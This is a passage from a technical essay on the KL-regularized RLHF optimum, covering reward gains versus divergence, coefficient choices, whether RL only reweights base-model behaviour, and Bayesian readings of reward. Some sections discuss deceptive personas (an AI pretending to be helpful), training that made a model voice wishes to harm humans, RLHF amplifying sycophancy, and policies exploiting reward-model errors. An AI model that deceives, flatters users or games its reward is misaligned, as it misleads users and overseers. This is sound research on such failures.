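Dymetman shows that the derivative of ln Z with respect to 1/β is the average reward under π*. Differentiating gives μ + σ²/β, so tilting raises the average reward by σ²/β. The KL divergence is the average reward divided by β, minus ln Z, which comes to σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

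gain in average reward = σ²/β = σ √(2 KL(π*‖π0)).

Halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence. The penalty cancels half of the gain, so J rises by σ²/(2β). The divergence depends only on the ratio σ/β. At β = 1, the optimal divergence is 0.5 nats for a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and 2 nats for one whose rewards have a standard deviation of 2. Using the same β for every prompt therefore produces more divergence on prompts where the base model's responses vary more in reward.

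*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) derives, by expanding in 1/β, that the Gaussian formulas hold approximately for other distributions when the tilt is small. In the three-response example, the reward variance under the base model is 0.3275. At β = 4, the formulas give a gain of 0.082 and a divergence of 0.0102 nats, and the exact values are 0.090 and 0.0116. At β = 0.1, the formulas give a gain of 3.3, but no policy can gain more than 1.65.

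Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) give an exact formula for any reward in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*:

gain = β [ KL(π*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π*) ].

The log-ratio ln(π*/π0) is r/β − ln Z, and the proof subtracts its average under π0 from its average under π*, which cancels ln Z. In the example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.252 and 0.209, and their sum is the gain of 0.461. The result generalizes the square-root law, because for Gaussian rewards the two divergences are equal and the formula reduces to σ²/β. The paper instead presents the result as disproving the law.

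Mroueh proves that the square root is also an upper limit when the reward has thin tails. The condition, called sub-Gaussian, is that for some constant s and every t, ln E_π0[exp(t(r − μ))] is at most t²s²/2. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, any policy π then satisfies

KL(π‖π0) ≥ t × gain − t²s²/2.

Setting t to gain/s² maximizes the right side, and rearranging gives gain ≤ s √(2 KL(π‖π0)). The constant s can be larger than the standard deviation σ. In the example at β = 1, the gain of 0.461 exceeds σ√(2 KL) = 0.406 because the rare high reward of C skews the distribution. The rewards span a range of 2, so s can be taken as 1, and the gain is below the resulting bound of 0.71.

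No bound of this kind holds for heavy tails. Suppose the base model produces a certain worthless response once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time and otherwise follows the base model gains 10 units of reward with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that KL regularization does not protect against reward errors with heavy tails.

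### The square-root relation in training runs

Bai and colleagues trained assistants of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and plotted reward against the square root of the KL divergence over training. The curves were approximately straight and, when the assistants shared a reward model, roughly parallel. Korbak and colleagues left this relation unexplained.

The Gaussian law gives a straight line in the same coordinates, with a slope of σ√2, but each point on that line is the optimum for a different β, whereas each of Bai and colleagues' curves passes through successive checkpoints of one run with β fixed at 0.001. The divergence in their runs was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 from a reward measured in Bradley–Terry units, where a difference of 0.1 corresponds to a preference of 52.5% to 47.5%. They concluded that the penalty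 probably had little effect and might be unnecessary. Their checkpoints were therefore far from the optimum for the β in use.

The checkpoints could still lie close to the optima for larger values of β. Suppose each step of an idealized training run tilts the current model by exp(ηr) for a small number η. Repeated tilts multiply, as in Rawlik and colleagues' method, so after n steps the model is exactly the tilted optimum for β = 1/(nη), even though training has no KL penalty. With Gaussian rewards, its divergence from the base model is σ²n²η²/2. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and the reward used in training eventually grows roughly in proportion to √KL.

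Real training falls short of this ideal because every update to a network's shared weights also changes probabilities in ways unrelated to reward, which adds divergence without adding reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the shortfall by estimating the whole curve of optima from 10,000 base-model samples per prompt, with β ranging from 0.01 to 10. They tested a 1-billion-parameter model on summarization and a 7-billion-parameter model on safety. PPO and GRPO checkpoints fell well below the curve at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search over training settings.

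Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, stayed close to the curve. This may be because it is close to optimal when rewards are Gaussian. Best-of-16, for example, has a divergence of 1.84 nats and gains 1.77 standard deviations, compared with 1.92 for the tilted optimum at the same divergence. At large divergences, though, the agreement is partly an artifact of estimating the curve from 10,000 samples. The estimated curve can't go beyond the best sample, which it reaches at a divergence of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, so it must meet best-of-N near that end. The true curve can only be higher there, so PPO and GRPO fall at least as far short of it as they do of the estimate.

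Bai and colleagues explained the straight line without using the tilted optimum. For a small change in the policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change and the reward grows in proportion to it. Any smooth path that starts at the base model and raises the reward therefore begins as a straight line when reward is plotted against the square root of the divergence. A divergence of 30 nats is still small in this sense, because over a 300-token response it is only 0.1 nats per token. So a straight line is weak evidence that a run follows the tilted optima, and the slope is more informative. A run with half the slope of the Gaussian line needs four times the divergence to reach the same reward.

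Other runs have visibly left the curve of optima. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) shows a standard RLHF run whose KL divergence overshot and then fell back, tracing a hook in the plot of reward against divergence. A run that stayed on the curve would have retraced its path. Repeating the training with different coefficients does not reliably trace the curve either. When *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* did this, the final rewards did not rise steadily with the divergence, which the paper attributes to noise in training.

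Gao and colleagues compared a KL penalty with early stopping. They trained with several penalty strengths and measured the true reward, as judged by their large reward model. The true reward depended only on the divergence reached, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping an unpenalized run early. They therefore treat their results as equivalent to varying β, but warn that the finding may be sensitive to their training settings. The penalized runs also had a larger gap between the reward they were trained on and the true reward. This implies that, at a given divergence, the penalty increased the training reward without increasing the true reward.

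### Coefficients in use

Published coefficients are mostly far below 1, and developers usually pick them by trial and error. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) used 0.02 for most runs and describes the choice as ad hoc, intended to keep the divergence in a range that seemed reasonable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human ratings of InstructGPT were best at about 0.01 to 0.02, and that both 0 and 2 did poorly. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) settled on 0.02 for a reward model trained on human choices and 0.002 for one trained on simulated choices, and notes that suitable values depend on the scale of the reward and on when training stops.

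*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used a KL coefficient of 0.05 for two models and 0.1 for a third. In a later test, 0.03 would have produced a higher true reward than 0.05. The paper also used 0.1 with GRPO, but warns that this value is not comparable with the others, because PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term.

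The best β also depends on how reliable the reward model is. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), lowering β caused large drops in overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model. A 70-billion-parameter model avoided these drops, and its best β was smaller. On a benchmark judged by GPT-4, however, the score was highest at the lowest β tried, probably because the reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences.

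Because the same β can lead to different divergences, some developers fix the divergence and let β vary. Ziegler and colleagues did this after runs that differed only in their random seed reached very different divergences. Their rule computes the divergence's relative error from the target, limits it to 20% in either direction, and changes β by a tenth of the result. β therefore rises when the divergence is too high and falls when it is too low, by at most 2% per step. With rewards scaled to a variance of 1, the Gaussian law predicts that the optimum reaches their targets of 6 and 10 nats at β = 0.29 and 0.22.

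Recent versions measure the divergence per token, so their targets look much smaller than Ziegler and colleagues' 6 nats over 24 tokens, which is 0.25 nats per token. *Pixelis* (2026), a method for models that work with images, targets 0.15 nats per token and lets β range from 0.001 to 100. Its controller responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change in error. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) multiplies or divides β by 1.5 whenever the divergence is more than 20% from a target of 0.03, but keeps β between 0.02 and 0.15, so it can miss the target if the required β lies outside that range.

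None of these rules explains how large the divergence should be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose an answer in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, based on how much preference data the reward model has learned from. They assume that the true rewards of responses are independent Gaussian draws. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and reveals nothing about the others, so the best a policy can do is to pick the best of those 2M. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

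σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The first term is the square-root law with K as the KL budget, and the second is a ceiling set by the data. They therefore recommend letting K grow in proportion to ln(pM), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks exploiting the reward model's errors. To test the formula, they treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, and optimized against them. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward and fit better than linear or square-root growth in M.

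Under the Gaussian law, a budget of K nats corresponds to β = σ/√(2K). If K = ln(pM), then β is 0.30σ with 300 relevant comparisons and 0.20σ with 300,000, so a thousandfold increase in data justifies lowering β by only about a third. These figures are rough because the theory fixes the budget only up to a constant and nobody can measure p directly.

The temperature also affects how quickly a model can learn its target from noisy rewards. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh study a learner that samples a response and sees a noisy reward in each of T rounds, and they measure its total shortfall in J relative to the tilted optimum. For an ordinary learner that seeks the single best response, the total shortfall in reward grows roughly as √T. At a fixed β, the shortfall in J grows only as (ln T)/β, because small errors in the estimated reward enter the KL divergence squared. Their bound is the smaller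 of the two rates, so the advantage over the ordinary learner disappears as β shrinks. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the two rates cross at a β of about 0.03.

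## Whether the optimum can only reweight what the base model already does

The tilted optimum multiplies the base model's probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β)/Z. This factor is always positive, so the optimum gives zero probability to exactly the responses that have zero probability under the base model. In this sense, it only reweights what the base model already does. People often take "only reweights" to mean the stronger claim that training cannot teach a model to do anything it could not do before.

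### Almost nothing has probability zero

A language model gives every possible next token a positive probability, because its last layer (a softmax) uses exponentials, which are never zero. Every sequence up to the maximum length therefore has a positive probability, including correct proofs that nobody has written and pages of gibberish. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current training adds no new reasoning ability, but they acknowledge that even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution given astronomically many attempts.

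In practice, the size of the factor exp(r/β) limits how much the optimum can raise a response's probability. If the running example also had a response D with a base probability of 10⁻⁹ and a reward of 5, D would become more probable than C when 10⁻⁹ exp(5/β) exceeds 0.05 exp(2/β), that is, when β is below 3/ln(5 × 10⁷), or about 0.17.

| β | Probability of C | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0.000008% |
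| 0.2 | 91% | 6% |
| 0.15 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 99.9995% |

The optimum changes abruptly as β falls. At β = 1, D is 85 times as likely as under the base model but still almost never appears. At β = 0.1, it is practically the only response, and the KL divergence from the base model is 20.7 nats. The change is similar with bounded rewards. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and the base model is right once in a billion attempts, the optimum is right 33% of the time at β = 0.05, but only about three times in a billion at β = 1.

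Training has a further limit that the formula leaves out, because it can reinforce only responses that the model produces. A developer who drew a million responses from the base model would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing D. Training can still reach D in stages if D shares its opening with responses that already score well, since rewarding those responses makes the opening more common.

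### What counts as new

A new sequence of tokens is the weakest kind of novelty. Most long responses are new in this sense, even those from an untrained model, and the formula allows all of them.

The optimum can reliably combine steps that the base model can do individually but rarely gets right in sequence. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently. It solves the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts on average. With a reward of 1 for success and β = 0.1, the optimum solves it 96% of the time. Whether this is a new ability or the same ability used more often is partly a matter of definition, but a user would notice the difference.

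The formula doesn't determine how the policy behaves on prompts that never appeared in training. It gives the best policy for each prompt separately, and the training objective averages only over the training prompts. If the policy could be any function, changing it on other prompts would therefore leave the objective unchanged. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so its behavior on unseen prompts depends on how the network generalizes.

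Tests of composition often mix the last two kinds of novelty. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) builds problems from 24 string-editing functions and tests the model on combinations that appear in neither its supervised nor its reinforcement-learning data. The paper's account of the reinforcement-learning stage is close to reweighting, because the model makes several attempts at the same prompt and the reward reinforces those that combine the functions correctly. But the test prompts are new too, so the formula can't predict how well the skill transfers to them.

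### Characters inside the base model

The text used in pretraining comes from many kinds of writer, so we can treat the base model as a mixture. It first draws a hidden source z, such as a type of author, with probability p(z), and then writes a response with probability π0(y|z). Since the reward depends only on the response, tilting multiplies each joint probability p(z)π0(y|z) by exp(r(y)/β). Summing over responses gives the new probability of the source:

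p*(z) = p(z) E[ exp(r/β) | z ] / Z.

The average is over the responses that source z would write. This update also has the form of Bayes' rule, with p(z) as the prior.

Suppose the sources are a careless writer (90%), a helpful AI (9.9%) and an AI that is only pretending to be helpful (0.1%). The careless writer's answers earn 0, and both AIs' answers earn 2. At β = 0.5 the probabilities become about 14%, 85% and 0.9%. The pretender is now nearly nine times as probable as before, but the odds between the two AIs are still 99 to 1 because their answers earn the same reward. Lowering β further makes the careless writer even less likely but doesn't change those odds.

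Hubinger and colleagues worried in 2023 that training for helpfulness might condition the model on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". If both would write equally good text, they get the same reward, and their relative odds stay as they were in the prior. Training can change those odds only if it includes a prompt on which the two would write different responses and those responses receive different rewards.

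The odds between two sources can change even when their average rewards are equal. Suppose one source's responses always get a reward of 1, while the other's get 0 or 2 with equal probability. At β = 0.5, their averages of exp(r/β) are 7.4 and 27.8, so the odds shift toward the second source by a factor of 3.8. As β shrinks, each source's weight depends more and more on its highest-reward responses.

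Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training on incorrect medical answers, for example, raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious or sarcastic. The tilt formula gives the same update when training permits only one response y, because the average of exp(r/β) for each source z is then proportional to π0(y|z), the probability that z would write y.

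The formula and persona selection differ on untrained prompts. The formula updates the distribution for each prompt separately, so making a careless writer less likely on coding questions doesn't make one less likely on medical questions. Persona selection adds the empirical claim that the network learns a single representation of the Assistant and uses it across prompts.

Its best evidence is a pair of experiments by other researchers. Training a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests made it express wishes to harm humans in unrelated conversations. The same code no longer had that effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. An update on character would predict this difference. Suppose a malicious programmer inserts a flaw unasked 50 times as often as a competent one. Each unrequested flaw is then strong evidence of malice, but a requested flaw is no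 evidence if both programmers would comply with the request. An account in which training only makes particular responses more common does not obviously explain the difference.

Marks and colleagues also point to interpretability work in which features extracted from a pretrained model's internal activity usually carry over to the trained assistant. They are unsure how complete their account is, and they leave open the possibility that the network has some agency of its own apart from the character it simulates. In that case, the odds between characters would not determine how the system behaves.

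### When a trait becomes more common

The same calculation works for any trait we can score. Let g(y) be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Its average under the optimum is E_π0[g exp(r/β)]/Z, and Z is itself the average of exp(r/β), so subtracting the base model's average leaves a covariance. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, state the result, given here with their inverse coefficient converted to β:

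E_π*[g] − E_π0[g] = Cov_π0( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z.

The trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward exp(r/β) among the base model's responses. If a fraction p of those responses have the trait, its frequency changes by p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over responses with and without the trait. When the tilt is weak, the sign of the change depends only on whether responses with the trait have a higher average reward than those without it.

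A strong tilt can reverse that sign. Suppose a user states a false belief, responses A and C agree with it, and B corrects it. Agreement has a base probability of 75% and an average reward of 0.13, compared with 1 for the correction. From these averages, a developer would expect training to reduce agreement, and at β = 1 it does, to 61%. But C has the highest reward of the three, so agreement becomes more common than in the base model once β falls below 0.38, and it reaches 92% at β = 0.25.

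This habit of endorsing a user's mistaken belief is called sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues trace it to the comparisons that train the reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting equals the average log-odds with which labelers prefer the agreeing response. This average can be negative even when labelers usually prefer agreement. If they prefer agreement 60–40 in nine comparisons out of ten and prefer correction 99–1 in the tenth, the average log-odds is slightly negative, so a weak tilt reduces agreement.

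They tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses endorsing the user's error and 64 correcting it, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The team then applied best-of-N to an instruction-tuned model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

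This supports the predicted direction of the effect but not its size. The theorem concerns responses sampled from the base model, but the 128 scored responses followed instructions to agree or correct. Best-of-N also gives a somewhat different distribution from π*, although a similar covariance formula holds for it, with a power of the reward's rank in place of the exponential.

Subtracting β ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing response, if that quantity is positive, also gives the smallest correction: the resulting policy is the closest to π* in KL divergence among all policies no more sycophantic than the base model. In the example at β = 0.25, the deduction is 0.32 and brings agreement back to the base model's 75%. In practice, this requires a detector for agreement, and the trained policy may exploit the detector's errors.

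Shapira and colleagues note that the factor p(1 − p) is nearly zero when the base model almost always gives the same kind of answer, and they infer that a confident model is protected. This holds for a weak tilt but not for a strong one. At β = 0.1, a trait that only response D has would go from one response in a billion to nearly all of them.

### What the optimum predicts about repeated attempts

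The largest body of evidence on reweighting comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer to a mathematical or coding problem. Researchers evaluate the trained models with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at large k measures the share of problems the model can solve given many attempts.

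With a reward of 1 or 0, the tilt raises the odds of success on every training problem by the same factor, whether the base model solves it 30% or 2% of the time. Pass@k under π* is therefore at least as high as under the base model for every k, so a model that has lost the ability to solve some of these problems is not at the optimum.

| Model | First problem | Second problem | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
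|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Tilted optimum, β = 0.2 | 98% | 75% | 87% | 100% |
| Narrowed model | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The narrowed model has three times the base model's accuracy and half its reach.

Yue and colleagues found that real training produces something like the last row. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems at k = 128 than its trained counterpart. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly all those the trained model could solve.

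A base model given 128 attempts might reach correct answers by guessing, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The team also measured how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model, and found that these responses matched the ones the base model was already most likely to give. That check covered only two problems, with 16 responses from each model.

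These results show that trained models often solve fewer problems than their base models when both are given many attempts. They are weaker evidence about the tilted optimum, because the paper's own controlled runs omitted the KL term, as much RLVR training does. Without that term, nothing in the objective protects rare correct solutions. Adding a KL term with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The theory gives no reason to expect this loss from a penalty. At that coefficient, the optimum would almost never answer wrongly and would keep the base model's proportions among correct answers, so the run probably stopped far from the optimum.

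A more direct test is to compare the probabilities of individual responses under the trained and base models, which anyone with both models can compute. At π* the log-ratio ln(π(y)/π0(y)) is the same for every correct response to a problem. If a trained model's log-ratio is higher for the correct responses that were most likely under the base model, training has sharpened the base model's distribution as well as reweighting it by reward.

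### Replies to the narrowing result

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls at large k but dispute the conclusion. They note that training usually samples eight answers per problem. If even one is right, the model's success rate is probably around one in eight, and at that rate at least one of 256 attempts will almost certainly be right. More training on that problem can't extend what the model can solve, but it keeps concentrating probability on the model's most common solutions.

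They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 mathematics problems, with the KL coefficient set to 0. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more went from solvable to unsolvable. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on the harder benchmarks rose above the base model's.

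They then built a method that puts most of the weight on such problems.

| Benchmark | Base model, pass@1 / pass@256 | New method, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 / 80.9 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks without any loss of reach, as it would under the tilted optimum. The 10-point gain on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30.

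"Unsolvable" in this work means no success in 256 attempts, so a problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts would be labeled unsolvable 77% of the time. Pure reweighting could make such a problem solvable in practice. The experiment therefore shows that RLVR can extend what a model solves in practice, but it does not show whether RLVR adds anything that a tilt could not.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how the frozen base model handles them and reaches a compatible diagnosis. It locates the losses in problems that the base model usually fails in one attempt but can solve in many. Its proposed method protects these rare solutions, and the paper does not claim that the method finds solutions the base model lacked.

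GRPO learns nothing from a problem the model fails every time, because it scores the answers only against one another and they all tie. Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving wrong answers −1 and keeping the penalty even when the whole group fails, which shifts probability from the observed mistakes to all other answers. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, instead use teacher-written solutions. In each of three rounds, they find problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model can solve, train it on the teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then continue with GRPO. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5.

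In the formula, the teacher's solutions change the base model, not the tilt. If a few examples raise D's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred, training can then find and reinforce it. This gain doesn't show that a reward alone could do the same.

### Choosing among known strategies

Experiments on public models can't show what a model already knew. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled the model's prior knowledge by inventing an arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. In some problems the model must find the result of a series of operations, and in others it is given the result and must find the starting number. The natural method is to work forward on the first type and backward on the second. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model one or both methods on problems of two to five steps, then trained it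 using GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 on problems of six to nine steps.

All the models started with about 80% accuracy on the short problems. After reinforcement learning on the longer ones, models that knew only the forward method leveled off at about 60% and those that knew only the backward method at about 50%. Models that had seen both methods at first chose between them at random, but they learned which method suits which problem and reached at least 95%. The team saw no new method emerge in any run, although training on longer problems did make the existing methods more reliable.

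The update over hidden sources describes this selection if z is the method. The methods start with equal prior probability, and the one that succeeds more often on a given problem gains probability. A model that has never seen the backward method gives it a prior near zero, and no realistic amount of sampling would produce it. The result holds for one small model and one artificial task. The similar starting scores show that accuracy before reinforcement learning is a poor predictor of what the training can achieve.

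### Sharpening without a reward

If training mostly makes likely solutions likelier, the same gains might be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to sample from the base model's distribution raised to the fourth power and renormalized. The resulting distribution is also a tilted optimum. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, point out that using the base model's log-probability as the reward gives π* proportional to a power of π0. With that reward, the fourth power corresponds to β = 1/3.

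Karan and Du's method repeatedly rewrites part of a response and tends to keep versions that the base model finds more probable. On the 500 problems of MATH500, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model solved 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with this method and 78.5% after GRPO. On programming problems, which the GRPO training had not covered, the method scored 57.3% and the GRPO model 53.7%. The method's pass@k also stayed high, but it generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

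So this base model already had much of the ability that GRPO brought out. The two procedures still differ, because sharpening ignores correctness. In the running example, raising the base model's probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing would give A, the response with the lowest reward, a probability of 98%. Sharpening helps only when the model's most probable answers tend to be right.

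Talwar and colleagues found that the samplers were not reaching their stated target. They behaved like a search for high-probability text, and keeping the most probable of several drafts recovered much of their gain. The team then trained models to match the sharpened distribution directly. One instruction-tuned Qwen model improved from 73.1% to 78.4% on MATH500, but a smaller Phi model did worse than with a sampler. The Qwen base model collapsed into very short answers, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which tends to be higher when there are fewer tokens.

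A milder power of 1.5 raised pass@k at large k above the unsharpened Qwen model's. The base model could therefore solve some problems more often than its ordinary samples suggested, which weakens the case for treating pass@k as a fixed ceiling on what it knows.

### Evidence from inside the network

Two studies of how training changes the network's internal activity reach different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training improves arithmetic reasoning by changing the final output distribution, without reshaping the internal representations of reasoning errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive in the first few checkpoints and active by the end, and interprets them as behavior that training built from scratch.

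The evidence from the 13 features is inconclusive, because a feature can be inactive only because the model rarely writes text that triggers it. A tilt strong enough to make such text common would activate the feature without creating it. Running the original base model on the trained model's responses would help separate the two cases, because a feature that becomes active there already existed before training.

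## Objections to reading reward as a likelihood

The closed form can be proved without interpreting exp(r/β) as a likelihood, so that interpretation is an additional claim. Critics object that nobody observed the event the posterior conditions on, that the posterior ignores the agent's uncertainty, and that the reward itself may be wrong.

### An event nobody observed

Levine set the probability of the optimality variable O to exp(r) because conditioning on O then produces the desired policy. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, call this choice "peculiar and arbitrary" and attribute its popularity to mathematical convenience. The choice is less arbitrary than it looks, because only an exponential gives a posterior that stays the same when a constant is added to every reward. But that argument does not identify an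 event that O represents, and nobody who trains a language model records whether O happened.

One reply is that a rational update doesn't need an event. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) start with a prior over an unknown quantity θ, such as a population median, and a loss that measures how badly each value of θ fits an observation x, which for the median is |θ − x|. They look for the distribution that best balances expected loss against distance from the prior, and they require coherence, meaning that two observations must give the same result whether they are processed together or one after the other. They prove that the distance must then be the KL divergence, so the updated distribution is proportional to the prior times exp(−loss). Setting the loss to −r/β and the prior to π0 gives π*. Coherence holds here too, since tilting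 by a helpfulness reward and then by a harmlessness reward is the same as tilting once by their sum.

The framework also covers information that has no probability model. Suppose an expert says θ is close to 0. Nobody knows how probable that remark would be under each value of θ, but a loss proportional to θ² captures its content. A reward is more like the expert's remark than like a measurement.

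McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, accept this formula but dispute that it always produces a belief posterior, which describes what someone should believe after seeing data. They distinguish this from a decision posterior, a randomized rule for choosing an action. They prove that the exponential update gives a belief posterior only when the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data.

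A small case shows how a reward can fail this condition. Suppose a labeler compares B with C once, and the reward model then gives the winner 1, the loser −1 and the unrated response A 0. At β = 1 the tilt multiplies the base probabilities by these factors:

| Outcome of the comparison | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B wins | 1 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| C wins | 1 | 0.37 | 2.72 |

If these were likelihoods, each column would list the probabilities of the two outcomes under one hypothesis, so it would sum to 1. We can multiply each row by its own constant without changing the posterior. The B and C columns sum to 1 only if we multiply both rows by 0.324, but then the A column sums to 0.648, so no likelihood produces this update. McAlinn and Takanashi's version of the test leaves out the row constants, which makes it too strict. The optimality variable passes the test only because its definition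 fixes the probability of one outcome, O = 1, and O = 0 gets the remaining probability.

The two kinds of posterior also differ in what the prior means. For Bissiri and colleagues, the prior is a belief about a fixed unknown. If a base model answers A 70% of the time, that 70% is not a degree of confidence that A is the right answer. McAlinn and Takanashi call the starting distribution of a decision posterior a reference rule, which describes default behavior and need not be a belief. That description fits a base model well.

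Their decision reading also gives a reason for the KL penalty. Expected reward alone always favors a single best action, so a rule that keeps some randomness must come from preferences that are not linear in the probabilities. McAlinn and Takanashi also require separability, meaning that if two tasks are unrelated and their rewards add, the best rule should handle each as if the other did not exist. Within a broad family of divergences, only KL meets this requirement. In the three-response problem, the KL divergence of the tilted optimum is 0.252 nats for one copy and exactly twice that, 0.504, for two independent copies. The χ² divergence rises from 0.725 to 1.976, so under a χ² penalty the right amount of change on one task would depend on the other.

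The two readings also differ over the scale of the loss. Bissiri and colleagues leave it free and suggest several ways to set it, such as matching the posterior's intervals to ordinary confidence intervals. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) calibrates it by matching the posterior's variance to the variance that repeated sampling would produce. Both methods assume that the data are being used to estimate some true value. A prompt to a language model has no true response to estimate, so the developer has to choose β according to how much the reward should count.

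A developer also cannot use the partition function Z as Bayesian evidence to choose between two reward models, because adding 1 to every score from one of them multiplies its Z by exp(1/β) without changing the policy.

### An event that people do observe

Labelers report which of two responses they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a labeler prefers y to a reference response with reward r0 is the sigmoid of the reward gap, 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r0))). This is a true likelihood, and conditioning the base model on the preference is ordinary Bayesian updating. In the running example with r0 = 0, the likelihoods of A, B and C are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, and the posterior probabilities are 0.61, 0.32 and 0.08. The tilted optimum at β = 1 is 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, a much larger change from the base model than the observed preference justifies.

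The gap widens at high rewards because the sigmoid saturates. Responses with rewards of 5 and 10 beat a reference whose reward is 0 with probabilities of 0.9933 and 0.99995. These likelihoods are nearly equal, but the tilt at β = 1 favors the second response by a factor of 148. The two likelihoods would differ by that factor only if about 750 labelers all preferred each response to the reference.

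The result depends heavily on the reference, though.

| Reference reward r0 | Likelihood at r = 5 | Likelihood at r = 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9933 | 0.99995 | 1.007 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 15 | 0.000045 | 0.0067 | 147 |

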